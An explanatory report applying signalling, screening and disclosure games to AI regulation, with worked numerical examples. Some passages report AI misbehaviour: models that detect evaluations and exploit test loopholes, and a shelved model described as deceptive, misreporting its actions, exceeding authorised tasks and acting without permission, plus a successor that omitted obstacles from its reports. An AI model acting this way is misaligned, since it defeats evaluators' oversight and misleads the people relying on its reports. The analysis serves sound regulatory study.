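# Game-theoretic models of AI regulators and developers when model safety is hidden

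## The regulator's problem when a model's safety is hidden

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Game-theoretic studies of artificial intelligence (AI) regulation usually begin with two players, a developer that has built a model and wants to release it, and a regulator that can allow or forbid the release. The developer knows more about the model's safety than the regulator does, but it earns money from a release whether or not the model is safe, so its assurances alone are weak evidence. Researchers therefore study which of the developer's actions count as evidence and which rules would lead developers with unsafe models to hold them back voluntarily. Most of their results so far are theorems and worked examples rather than observations of AI firms.

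### Why the regulator cannot simply look

A regulator could have the model inspected, but outsiders rarely get enough access. The weakest kind is black-box access, in which an auditor can send the model inputs and see its outputs, but not what happens in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. These sources seldom show the conditions under which a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Some developers do give an assessor access to internal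 files, usually under a private contract, and they can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings.

Better access would still leave the regulator with a finite number of tests. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that fails on one sample of test questions may pass on the next, so every verdict carries statistical error. More questions reduce that error, but they do not help if the test differs from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that it is still difficult to infer real-world behaviour and worst-case risk from laboratory results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish test settings from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could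 escape notice before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluation results alone cannot express risk.

The developer has the training records and internal test results, but even it does not know everything about its model's risks. Brundage and colleagues give developers' limited understanding of their systems' external risks as one reason for audits. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The usual assumption in the games that the developer knows for certain whether its model is safe is therefore a simplification, but much of the reasoning still holds if the developer merely has a better estimate than the regulator.

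### Hidden type and hidden action

Game theorists distinguish two things a regulator may not see. A *type* is a fact that holds before the game begins and that only one player knows, in this case whether the trained model is safe. A *hidden action* is something a player does during the game that the other can't see, such as how hard the developer searches for dangerous capabilities or how well it guards the model against theft.

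Hidden type and hidden action both occur in the industry that Brundage and colleagues describe. Responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost. Economists call the result adverse selection, a problem of hidden type. Managers may also press a firm's safety team to narrow its tests or sign off early to meet a launch date, which is hidden action. To address hidden type, the regulator needs the developer to reveal what it knows, while hidden action requires incentives to be careful, such as random audits and penalties. In real cases the two problems overlap, since a model's type today is largely the product of what its developer did last year.

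### The base example

Suppose a model is safe with probability 0.6. This is the regulator's *prior*, its belief before it sees anything the developer does or any test result. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Safe model (probability 0.6) | Unsafe model (probability 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, on release | 10 | 10 |
| Society, on release | 10 | −30 |
| Both, on refusal | 0 | 0 |

The regulator cares about society's payoff and does not add the developer's profit to it. If it approves on the prior alone, society can expect

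0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−30) = 6 − 12 = −6.

Refusal is worth 0, so the regulator refuses, even though the model is more likely safe than not. For a general belief *q* that the model is safe, approval is worth 10*q* − 30(1 − *q*), or 40*q* − 30, which is zero at the *approval threshold* of *q* = 0.75. The threshold equals the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss, so it depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss were 300 instead of 30, the threshold would be about 0.97. The threshold also depends on whose payoffs the regulator counts. A regulator that added the developer's profit to society's payoff would have a threshold of 0.5 and would approve the model based on the prior alone.

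Evidence turns the prior into a *posterior*, the regulator's belief after it has seen a test result or an action of the developer. By Bayes' rule, raising the belief from 0.6 to 0.75 takes evidence that is at least twice as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. Suppose an unsafe model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 prompts on average, a safe one never does, and the regulator tries 1,000 prompts. The unsafe model will give no dangerous answers about 90% of the time, so a clean run raises the posterior only to 0.62. The regulator would need about 7,000 clean answers to reach 0.75. This assumes that the model behaves the same way under test as in use. If an unsafe model always detects the test and behaves well, a clean run is equally likely from either type, and the belief stays at 0.6 however many prompts the regulator tries.

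With full information, the regulator would release the safe models and refuse the rest, and society would expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 per model. Without any evidence, the regulator's best policy is to refuse every model, including the safe ones, which yields 0. Hidden information therefore lowers society's expected value by 6 per model in this example, which is also the most that any remedy can add. The full-information outcome is the benchmark for the games that follow. Each is judged by how close it comes to that outcome and how much value it loses to testing, delay or safety measures that developers take only for show.

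A small change to the example shows the damage from hidden action. Suppose that before training, when the developer does not yet know how the model will turn out, it can spend 2 on extra care to raise the chance of a safe model from 0.6 to 0.9. If the regulator could see the care, it would approve the model, because 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.75. Society would expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, and the developer would keep 8. But the regulator cannot see the care, and a developer confident of approval would skip it and save the 2. The regulator foresees this, so it still puts the chance of a safe model at 0.6 and refuses approval. Society and the developer both get 0, instead of 6 and 8.

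### Signals, offers and equilibria

In a *signalling* game, the informed developer moves first and the regulator draws conclusions from its action. The developer can state that its model is safe, which takes no effort and which the regulator cannot check. Developers of both types therefore do so, the posterior stays at 0.6 and the regulator refuses. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which all types act alike and the regulator learns nothing.

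In a *separating equilibrium*, the types act differently, so the action reveals the type. Suppose the developer can take a visible step that costs more than 10 if its model is unsafe and less than 10 if its model is safe. Then only safe developers gain by taking the step in return for approval. The regulator's posterior that the model is safe goes to 1 when it sees the step and to 0 when it does not, so it approves exactly the safe models. Society gets its payoff of 6, while the safe developers pay for the step out of their profits. The main question about costly signals is whether the costs of any real safety measure follow this pattern.

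Both outcomes are *perfect Bayesian equilibria*, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply at every point of the game, given what that player believes there, and that beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. If both types pool and nobody takes the costly step, Bayes' rule does not determine what the regulator should believe when a developer unexpectedly takes it. The regulator may then believe that such a developer is probably unsafe, and this belief is enough to keep safe developers from taking the step. The same game can therefore have a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the theory alone does not always determine which to expect.

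In *screening*, the uninformed regulator moves first and offers terms to which safe and unsafe developers respond differently. Suppose it offers a licence that requires the developer to pay 12 if the model later proves unsafe, and harm is always discovered. A safe developer accepts and keeps its payoff of 10. An unsafe developer would end up with 10 − 12 = −2, so it declines.

Terms of this kind must meet two conditions. *Incentive compatibility* means that each type does at least as well with the option meant for it as with any other. The regulator wants the unsafe developer not to release, and that developer does prefer the 0 it gets from holding back to the −2 it gets from releasing. The *participation constraint* means that a type accepts the terms only if they leave it no worse off than staying out, and the safe developer's payoff of 10 easily satisfies this. A flat licence fee of 12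 would deter unsafe developers just as well, but it would fail the participation constraint for safe ones and leave no developers in the market. The penalty does not deter an unsafe developer that has only 5 to lose, because releasing still leaves it with 5. Menus of rules, which let developers choose among several sets of terms, build on the same two conditions.

Singh and colleagues study a screening game for a regulator with black-box access. A developer pays a fee to enter the market, and the value of its licence depends on the test evidence. The regulator wants to design the licences so that non-compliant developers cannot expect to recover the fee from any of them, but each compliant developer can from at least one. When both conditions hold, only compliant developers enter. The paper calls this the perfect market outcome, and it is the counterpart of the full-information benchmark.

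The regulator cannot always achieve the benchmark, even in theory. Singh and colleagues prove that it can do so only if the rule counts every random mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant. A mixture's expected earnings are the average of what its parts would earn, so licences that are not profitable for the parts cannot be profitable for the mixture. Checklists tend to break this condition. For example, one model may fail only the first item on a list and another only the second, but a developer that switches between them at random may pass both items on average. The regulator must then either let the two failing models in or turn away a service that meets its written standard.

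### A failure without hidden information

Regulation can go wrong even when nothing is hidden. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a game in which the regulator sets and can enforce minimum safety levels, called floors. An upstream firm builds a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular use and may make it safer before it goes on sale. Each firm pays the square of the safety it adds, and the two share revenue equal to the final safety level.

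When the upstream and downstream firms split revenue evenly without regulation, each adds 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns about 0.19. If the regulator imposes a floor of 0.49 on the downstream firm alone, safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the product already exceeded the floor. The upstream firm can now invest nothing, because the downstream firm will still raise safety to 0.49 by itself, earning 0.245 in revenue at a cost of 0.240. The upstream firm's profit rises to 0.245, while the downstream firm's falls almost to zero.

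A lower floor can cause a larger drop. By the same formulas, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety to the level of the floor, so a floor of 0.38 reduces it to 0.38. Below 0.375, the upstream firm prefers its old investment and the floor changes nothing. The authors calculate that a floor of 0.49 still reduces safety to 0.49 when the firms bargain over the revenue split. They prove that, with costs of this shape, some floor on the downstream firm backfires whenever the two firms share revenue.

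Safety floors for both firms can work much better. If the regulator requires 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream, safety doubles to 1 and each firm earns 0.25, more than without regulation, because each can rely on the other's contribution. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues find no case where regulating only the upstream firm backfires.

These results come from algebra and simulation that treat safety as a single number. Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the game does not measure any existing law. It does separate hidden information from a second problem, which is that a regulator that could see every model's safety perfectly might still place a safety floor on the wrong firm. Hidden information is therefore only one of several causes of regulatory failure.

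## Costly safety measures as signals

A developer with a safe model would like to convince the regulator by taking safety measures that a developer with an unsafe model would not copy. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signaling in a job market in 1973. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able applicants find education easier, so a long education can be evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing useful. In the same game applied to AI, the developer is the applicant, the regulator is the employer, and safety measures take the place of education.

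### Spence's game with a developer as sender

The developer knows whether its model is safe and chooses a level of safety assurance, *e*. Assurance stands for any visible and expensive effort, such as longer testing or an outside review. Each unit costs the developer 1 if the model is safe and 2 if it is unsafe, perhaps because reviewers of an unsafe model keep finding faults that the developer has to explain. The regulator sees *e*, updates its belief, and approves or refuses the release. As in the base example, a release earns the developer 10, the prior is 0.6 and the approval threshold is 0.75.

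With approval, a safe developer keeps 10 − *e* and an unsafe one 10 − 2*e*. Without approval, they lose *e* and 2*e*. In a separating equilibrium the unsafe developer chooses no assurance and gets 0, while the safe developer chooses some level *e* and wins approval. This requires two things:

- The unsafe developer does not gain by copying: 10 − 2*e* ≤ 0, so *e* is at least 5.
- The safe developer still finds the effort worthwhile: 10 − *e* ≥ 0, so *e* is at most 10.

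Any level of assurance from 5 to 10 separates safe developers from unsafe ones, provided the regulator treats any lower level as a sign of an unsafe model. Society gets its full-information payoff of 6 at every level in this range. The lowest level, 5, costs the safe developer half its profit. The unsafe developer is indifferent at exactly 5, so a real regulator would want slightly more. Assurance does not change the model in this version of the game, so the safe developer spends the money only to persuade the regulator. If the same measures also made the model safer, part of the spending would have a direct benefit.

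The separation depends on the *single-crossing condition*, which holds when each extra unit of assurance costs an unsafe developer more than a safe one. In the example, a safe developer will add a unit if this raises its chance of approval by more than 10 percentage points, while an unsafe developer needs more than 20. The name comes from a graph of assurance against the chance of approval. A curve joining combinations that a safe developer likes equally well crosses the corresponding curve for an unsafe developer only once.

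A high cost alone does not show that a developer is safe. If assurance cost both types 1 per unit, deterring the unsafe developer would take 10 units, which would use up the safe developer's entire profit. The required level is the unsafe developer's gain from release divided by its unit cost, so it rises with that gain. Suppose the unit cost is 2 and an unsafe model would earn 20 because its developer left out restrictions that customers dislike. Deterrence then takes 10 units, and the safe developer again has no profit left. If the unsafe developer instead gains the original 10, an expected fine of 4 on unsafe models cuts that gain to 6, so 3 units are enough and the safe developer keeps 7.

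### Partial imitation and the regulator's beliefs

Below 5 units, an unsafe developer that could count on approval would copy the signal. That does not make the signal worthless, because the game also has *hybrid* equilibria, in which the unsafe developer copies only some of the time. Take a level of 4. All safe developers choose it, and so do half of the unsafe ones. When the regulator sees 4 units, its posterior is

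0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75,

which is exactly the threshold. The regulator is then indifferent and can approve some of the time. If it approves with probability 0.8, an unsafe developer that imitates expects 0.8 × 10 − 8 = 0, the same as it gets by staying out, so it is willing to randomise. The balance has to be this exact. With less imitation the regulator would always approve, and every unsafe developer would want to join in. With more, it would always refuse, and nobody would pay for the signal.

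| Equilibrium (prior 0.6) | Safe developer | Unsafe developer | Society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assurance, regulator refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid at 4 units | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Separation at 5 units | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Separation at 10 units | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Society gains nothing from the hybrid equilibrium, even though the regulator learns something, because the evidence only brings the regulator's belief to the point where approval and refusal are worth the same. Safe developers gain, so an industry might praise a safety practice that brings the public no benefit on average.

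That leaves the refusing pool, in which nobody takes any measures because the regulator would distrust anyone who did. In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for such beliefs called the *intuitive criterion*. When the regulator sees an unexpected action, it should rule out any type that could not have gained from it even with the most favourable response, provided that another type could have.

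Suppose everyone expects the refusing pool, but a developer provides 6 units. An unsafe developer would end up with 10 − 12 = −2 even if the regulator approved, which is worse than the 0 it gets by doing nothing. A safe developer would end up with 4 if approved. The regulator should therefore conclude that the model is safe and approve it. Safe developers can foresee this, so they provide the 6 units and the pool breaks down. The same argument rules out the hybrid at 4 units, since a safe developer could provide 5.5 and end up with 4.5. It also rules out every separating equilibrium above 5 units, leaving only the one at 5.

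This result is hard to apply because the regulator must know what assurance costs an unsafe developer and how much that developer would earn from a release. If some unsafe developers could provide assurance at 1.2 per unit instead of 2, they would still profit from matching any level below 8.3 units, so a level of 6 would be weak evidence of safety. The regulator must also assume that developers have reasoned the same way. I would not expect that in the first few cases under a new law, and no experiment on AI firms has tested it.

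### When the regulator is already fairly confident

Signaling can also fail when the regulator is optimistic enough to approve models without it. If the prior is 0.8 instead of 0.6, it exceeds the threshold, so the regulator approves every model without any assurance and both types keep 10. A safe developer cannot get more than that, so proving its safety would only cost it money. This pooling equilibrium survives the intuitive criterion because neither type could gain from an unexpected signal.

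Society's expected gain from this pooling equilibrium is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per model, compared with 8 if it could tell the models apart. Separation at 5 units of assurance is still an equilibrium and would yield 8, but both types of developer prefer pooling. Pooling can also be an equilibrium when it involves wasteful assurance. If the regulator regards a developer that skips 2 units of assurance as probably unsafe, all developers provide the 2 units and win approval, and the regulator learns nothing. A safety practice that the whole industry follows could be wasteful in this way.

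In Spence's job market, by contrast, an employer can raise the wage a little each time its opinion of the applicant improves, so an able worker always has something to gain by standing out. A regulator that can only approve or refuse offers no further reward once its opinion of the developer is above the approval threshold. If the possible harm is large enough to raise that threshold above 0.8, safe developers again have a reason to show that they are safe.

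### Which safety measures cost an unsafe developer more

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea of costly signals to AI. It mainly concerned misunderstanding between states, but one of its three case studies dealt with companies that release large language models. That case study covered a delayed release and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks. The examples are dated, but the study's classification of signals is still useful.

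CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. This is a looser requirement than Spence's, since a price that both types pay equally does not separate them. The study lists four kinds of signal, and the single-crossing condition gives a different verdict on each:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment, for instance to test models before release. It costs more for a developer that expects to break the commitment, provided that someone would notice.
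- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start, as with investment in test facilities. A laboratory costs the same whoever builds it, so it mostly shows that the developer has money. It can still separate the types if only a safe developer expects to stay in business long enough to recover the investment.
- *Installment costs* fall due later, as with continuing verification of a system. An unsafe developer has more to fear from each new inspection.
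- *Reducible costs* come at the start but shrink with later conduct. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, which a developer might recover by using what it learns about them.

A delayed release is harder to classify because a safe developer also loses sales with each month of delay, and may lose more than an unsafe one if its model is the better product. Delay satisfies the condition only if something happens in the meantime that the unsafe developer would rather avoid, such as outside testing. A system card is inexpensive for either developer to write, so any force it has as a signal must come from claims that others can check or from penalties for false ones.

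Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes the resulting dilemma. Developers can send cheap signals without changing their behaviour much, while costly ones may keep them from competing successfully. She also asks how easily a developer could send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate, and whether a signal loses its meaning once everyone knows rewards depend on it.

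Good signals can be especially expensive for safe developers. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that the information needed to show that a system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. In the base example, a safe developer would refuse an inspection that cost it more than 10 in lost trade secrets, however convincing the result. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm certain claims without publishing all the evidence, which would lower that cost. He also proposes rewarding whistleblowers who expose false claims, which would make it more costly for unsafe developers to imitate safe ones. Both changes would widen the cost gap between safe and unsafe developers that separation depends on, but his essay is a research agenda and does not measure either effect.

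### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a more recent action for outsiders to interpret. It had planned to release the model in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which it does not name, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

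OpenAI itself had declared that this model fell short, so the open question is whether OpenAI is the kind of company that holds back unsafe models. If it is, a regulator has more reason to trust the next model it releases.

There is a fair case for that reading. GPT-6.1 Astra was in some respects a better product than GPT-6 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less likely to give up on difficult work. OpenAI was also competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. A company that cared only about sales might have released the model and dealt with the complaints later.

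The other reading is that the model was too flawed to sell, so even a careless developer would have shelved it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, relied on external tools when this was unsafe, and could not accurately tell users what it was doing. Business customers would dislike these faults whatever they thought about AI safety. Outside pressure may also have made a release less attractive. Digital Trends mentions a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents in the same week and a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general.

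Shelving a faulty model is weaker evidence that a developer is careful if a careless developer might also shelve it for business reasons. Suppose a regulator thinks the probability that a developer is careful is 0.6, and a careful developer would shelve such a model 90% of the time. If a careless developer would shelve it 30% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the decision to shelve it raises the regulator's probability to 0.82. If the faults are bad enough for business that a careless developer would shelve it 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.69. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

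Later events suggest that the decision cost OpenAI less than cancelling a product normally would. Digital Trends reports that the company hoped to reuse the base model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than two months after it shelved the earlier model (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time, so it had investors to reassure as well as regulators.

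The successor's test results are mixed. In its system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model was close to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.1 had also fallen short on honest reporting, so OpenAI did not simply wait until that problem was gone. It did publish the unfavourable result, but the card does not directly compare the new model with GPT-6.1, so it does not show how much OpenAI had repaired.

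The shelving is therefore some evidence of care, but probably not strong evidence. It would be stronger evidence if customers would not have noticed or minded the flaw, as with a capability that endangers third parties. The same test applies to restricted releases, such as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos.

### When AI makes imitation cheaper

Two economics papers from 2026 examine what happens to costly signals when senders can buy AI assistance. Both discuss signals in general, mainly using job applicants and workers as examples, and neither deals with AI developers and their regulators.

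*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses a game in which a sender of high or low ability submits a piece of work, such as a written application. The receiver sees the work but not how the sender produced it. Without AI, better work takes more effort from a low-ability sender than from a high-ability one. AI reduces the effort for both and narrows this difference. In full separation, where the work reveals the sender's ability, a high-ability sender may then have to produce so much more that the extra effort outweighs the effort AI saves.

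In the base example, suppose an AI tool lowers the cost of a unit of assurance from 1 to 0.8 for a safe developer and from 2 to 1.25 for an unsafe one. Deterring the unsafe developer now takes 8 units instead of 5. The safe developer pays 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 and keeps 3.6, down from 5 before the tool, even though each unit costs it less. If the tool had instead halved both costs, the safe developer would have had to provide 10 units at 0.5 each and would still have kept 5, because the amount it keeps depends only on the ratio between the two costs.

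Vaccari also shows how separation can break down completely. The low-ability sender saves more effort with AI, so it will pay a subscription fee for less ambitious work than the high-ability sender would. Just above the level where it starts paying, it can improve its work with less extra effort than a high-ability sender who still works by hand. This reverses the high-ability sender's usual advantage over that range, so a small improvement no longer reveals ability. The high-ability sender has to make a large jump to stand out, and may decide that it isn't worth the money.

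In one of Vaccari's numerical examples, producing a unit of quality by hand costs a low-ability sender 10 and a high-ability sender 8, and both types submit work of quality 0.035. By the paper's formulas, a high-ability sender would have to exceed a quality of about 0.53 to distinguish itself, at an extra cost of about 0.33. It would gain only 0.2 from being recognized as high ability, because four in five senders are and the receiver already rates everyone highly. This pooling equilibrium also passes a stricter test of beliefs than the intuitive criterion.

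Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, find that AI does less damage to the information that signals carry. In their game, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. If workers cannot also sell output, there is always an equilibrium in which submitted work still reveals every worker's ability. But purchases by weaker workers raise the standard that stronger ones must meet, and unless AI is very cheap, the strongest work harder than they would without it. Where the submitted work has no value of its own, as in education, no worker gains from access to AI in that equilibrium.

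There is some field evidence that AI weakens written signals. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a 2025 estimate by Cui and colleagues that the link between cover letter quality and the chance of a callback was half as strong after an AI writing tool arrived. Employers gave more weight to work histories.

This suggests that safety documents face the same difficulty. A developer that has done little safety work can use AI to produce a long, well-organised account of its precautions, so a regulator that was impressed by thoroughness will have to expect more of it from everyone. The comparison is limited because regulators can check factual claims in a safety document and may be able to punish false ones, which employers seldom do with cover letters. Vaccari's results about how AI companies price their tools also apply poorly to frontier developers, because they own such tools themselves.

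Vaccari's game includes a second kind of evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. The high-ability sender has a larger cost advantage in this evidence than in written work, so in the least costly separating equilibrium, the sender provides as much of it as the receiver can handle before adding any written work. If the receiver has enough capacity, the supervised evidence alone separates the types. With somewhat less capacity, partial imitation can persist even after full pooling has disappeared. For AI safety, the closest counterpart is testing under outside supervision, which depends on how many qualified testers a regulator has and how much access they get. Test results that the regulator can verify are even stronger evidence, because an unsafe developer may be unable to produce good ones however much it spends.

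## Disclosure rules and the decision to test

Even when a regulator can verify test results, the developer still decides which results the regulator sees. In 1981, two economists independently argued that, under certain conditions, a seller who is allowed to stay silent will reveal everything, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this argument *unravelling*. For AI, one of those conditions is that the regulator knows the developer has tested its model, and disclosure rules can affect whether developers test at all.

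### Why silence counts as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument using the example of a seller of apples. A closed box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number. He may keep quiet, but he can't lie. If he says the box holds at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

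The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose each developer has a test score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely, and the regulator permits sales worth twice the score it expects.

- If every developer stays silent, the regulator expects a score of 3 and permits sales of 6. Developers with scores of 4 and 5 could have sales of 8 and 10, so they disclose.
- Silence now comes only from scores of 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so it earns 4. A developer with a score of 3 would earn 6 by disclosing, so it does.
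- Silence now averages 1.5 and earns 3. A developer with a score of 2 would earn 4 by disclosing, so it does too.
- Only a score of 1 is left, and the regulator can infer it from silence.

No group of developers with different scores can stay silent together, because the best of them always does better by leaving the group.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and mentioned a firm facing a regulator as one application. In his game, the interested party holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The decision-maker assumes that any information the party withholds is very unfavourable, so the party does best to disclose everything.

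If the argument holds, a law requiring developers to disclose their results adds nothing to a law against lying. Grossman assumed honest sellers to isolate what a disclosure duty would add. He also chose a hard case, in which a single seller offers a new product to customers who have never used it and will not buy again. Frontier developers often sell new products too, so the absence of close competitors would not by itself defeat the argument.

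Grossman also considers quality that is expensive to verify, such as how well a car is built. Buyers can see whether the car breaks down, which lets the seller offer a warranty against breakdowns. In his game, buyers who dislike risk read anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality, so the seller offers a full one. A developer could similarly accept full liability for specified incidents. As with penalties, the promise would mean little from a developer with few assets.

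### The conditions for unravelling

The argument depends on four conditions, and a regulator of AI can't take any of them for granted.

- The regulator can verify the results. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which is too vague to check. "Our model is safe" resembles the doctor's claim, while a score on a named test under stated conditions is closer to the diamond's weight.
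- Disclosure is free. A developer may instead lose trade secrets or give attackers useful information.
- The regulator knows that the developer has the results. Otherwise it can't tell a developer that is hiding something from one that has nothing to show.
- The developer gains whenever the regulator's opinion of its model improves.

In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) defended the first condition for company managers by noting that they learn about their firms from the budgets they read and draft. Developers likewise have test logs and internal reports they could show a regulator. But a log proves only what happened in one test, which the regulator may be unable to repeat.

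A cost of disclosure can stop the unravelling partway. Suppose disclosure costs 2.5 in the example with five scores, and developers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 stay silent, which earns each of them 4. A developer with a score of 3 would earn only 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 by disclosing, so it stays silent, while a developer with a score of 4 would earn 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 and discloses. The regulator then can't tell the worst developers from those with middling scores.

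The third condition is doubtful for models that developers use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that policymakers know little about these models and that no standard procedure exists for reporting on them. A regulator that doesn't know a model exists cannot draw conclusions from the developer's silence about its test results.

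The fourth condition fails when the regulator is already confident and can only approve or refuse, as happened with costly signals. With a prior of 0.9, in one equilibrium every developer has a result but stays silent, and the regulator approves them all. A small extra reward for disclosure, such as a few customers who prefer models with published results, restores the unravelling. The next example assumes such a reward but leaves it out of the payoffs because it can be tiny.

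### Developers that may not have tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. His explanation was that investors do not know whether a manager has any such information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

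Suppose the prior is 0.9 and half of all developers have tested their models with a perfectly accurate test. The regulator cannot see which ones. Developers that know their models are safe disclose the result, and those that know their models are unsafe stay silent, as do the untested. Of every 100 developers, 45 disclose and 55 are silent. The silent group consists of 45 untested developers with safe models, 5 untested developers with unsafe models and 5 that know their models are unsafe. The posterior after silence is therefore

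45 / 55 = 0.82.

This exceeds the approval threshold of 0.75, so the regulator approves silent developers, including the 5 that know their models are unsafe. It does so even though it fully understands why they stay silent.

If a share *t* of developers has tested, the regulator's posterior probability that a silent developer's model is safe is 0.9(1 − *t*) / (1 − 0.9*t*), which falls to the approval threshold when *t* is two thirds. Beyond that point, the regulator refuses every silent developer, including untested developers whose models are safe. The last column below shows what society would get if the regulator could force tested developers to disclose, while still approving the untested.

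| Share tested | Posterior after silence | Response to silence | Untested safe models refused | Society, voluntary disclosure | Society, forced disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | Approve | None | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 0.82 | Approve | None | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 0.64 | Refuse | 18% of all models | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 0 | Refuse | None | 9.0 | 9.0 |

When half of developers are tested, voluntary disclosure gives society the same payoff as no testing, because the regulator approves every model either way. Forced disclosure raises that payoff by 1.5 per model by stopping the 5 in 100 models that developers know to be unsafe. When 80% are tested, forced disclosure helps instead by assuring the regulator that a silent developer is untested, so the regulator no longer has to refuse safe models out of suspicion.

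Dye's problem is serious mainly when the regulator starts out optimistic about safety. With the base prior of 0.6, the regulator refuses developers that disclose no test result, whatever share of them has tested, so an unsafe developer gains nothing by posing as untested. A developer would then pay for a test, because testing replaces certain refusal with a 60% chance of earning 10.

### Choosing not to know

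The comparison of voluntary and forced disclosure holds the share of tested developers fixed, but developers decide whether to test. Keep the prior at 0.9, and suppose a law requires developers to disclose any results they have but lets them choose whether to test. The regulator knows that a silent developer is untested, so it approves. A developer that does not test earns 10. One that does test earns 10 if the model proves safe and 0 if it proves unsafe, or

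0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

on average, before paying for the test. Developers would therefore turn down even a free test. Society gets 6 per model instead of the 9 it would get if all developers tested and disclosed. The law was meant to bring out bad news, but it gives developers a reason not to look for any.

Without the disclosure duty, a developer can show a good result and hide a bad one, so a free test does not put its approval at risk as long as the regulator accepts silence. In 1985, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that a disclosure duty can leave buyers less informed by discouraging testing. If testing is free and disclosure is voluntary, a seller cannot convincingly claim that it hasn't tested. Buyers assume a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so the seller tests and discloses. A disclosure duty makes the claim believable, because a seller that had tested would have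 had to disclose the result.

Similarly, voluntary disclosure doesn't guarantee that developers will test. If testing is free and disclosure brings a small reward, they all test, the regulator refuses anyone who stays silent, and society's payoff is 9. If testing is costly, a worse equilibrium is possible in which nobody tests and the regulator approves everyone, because the small reward doesn't cover the cost.

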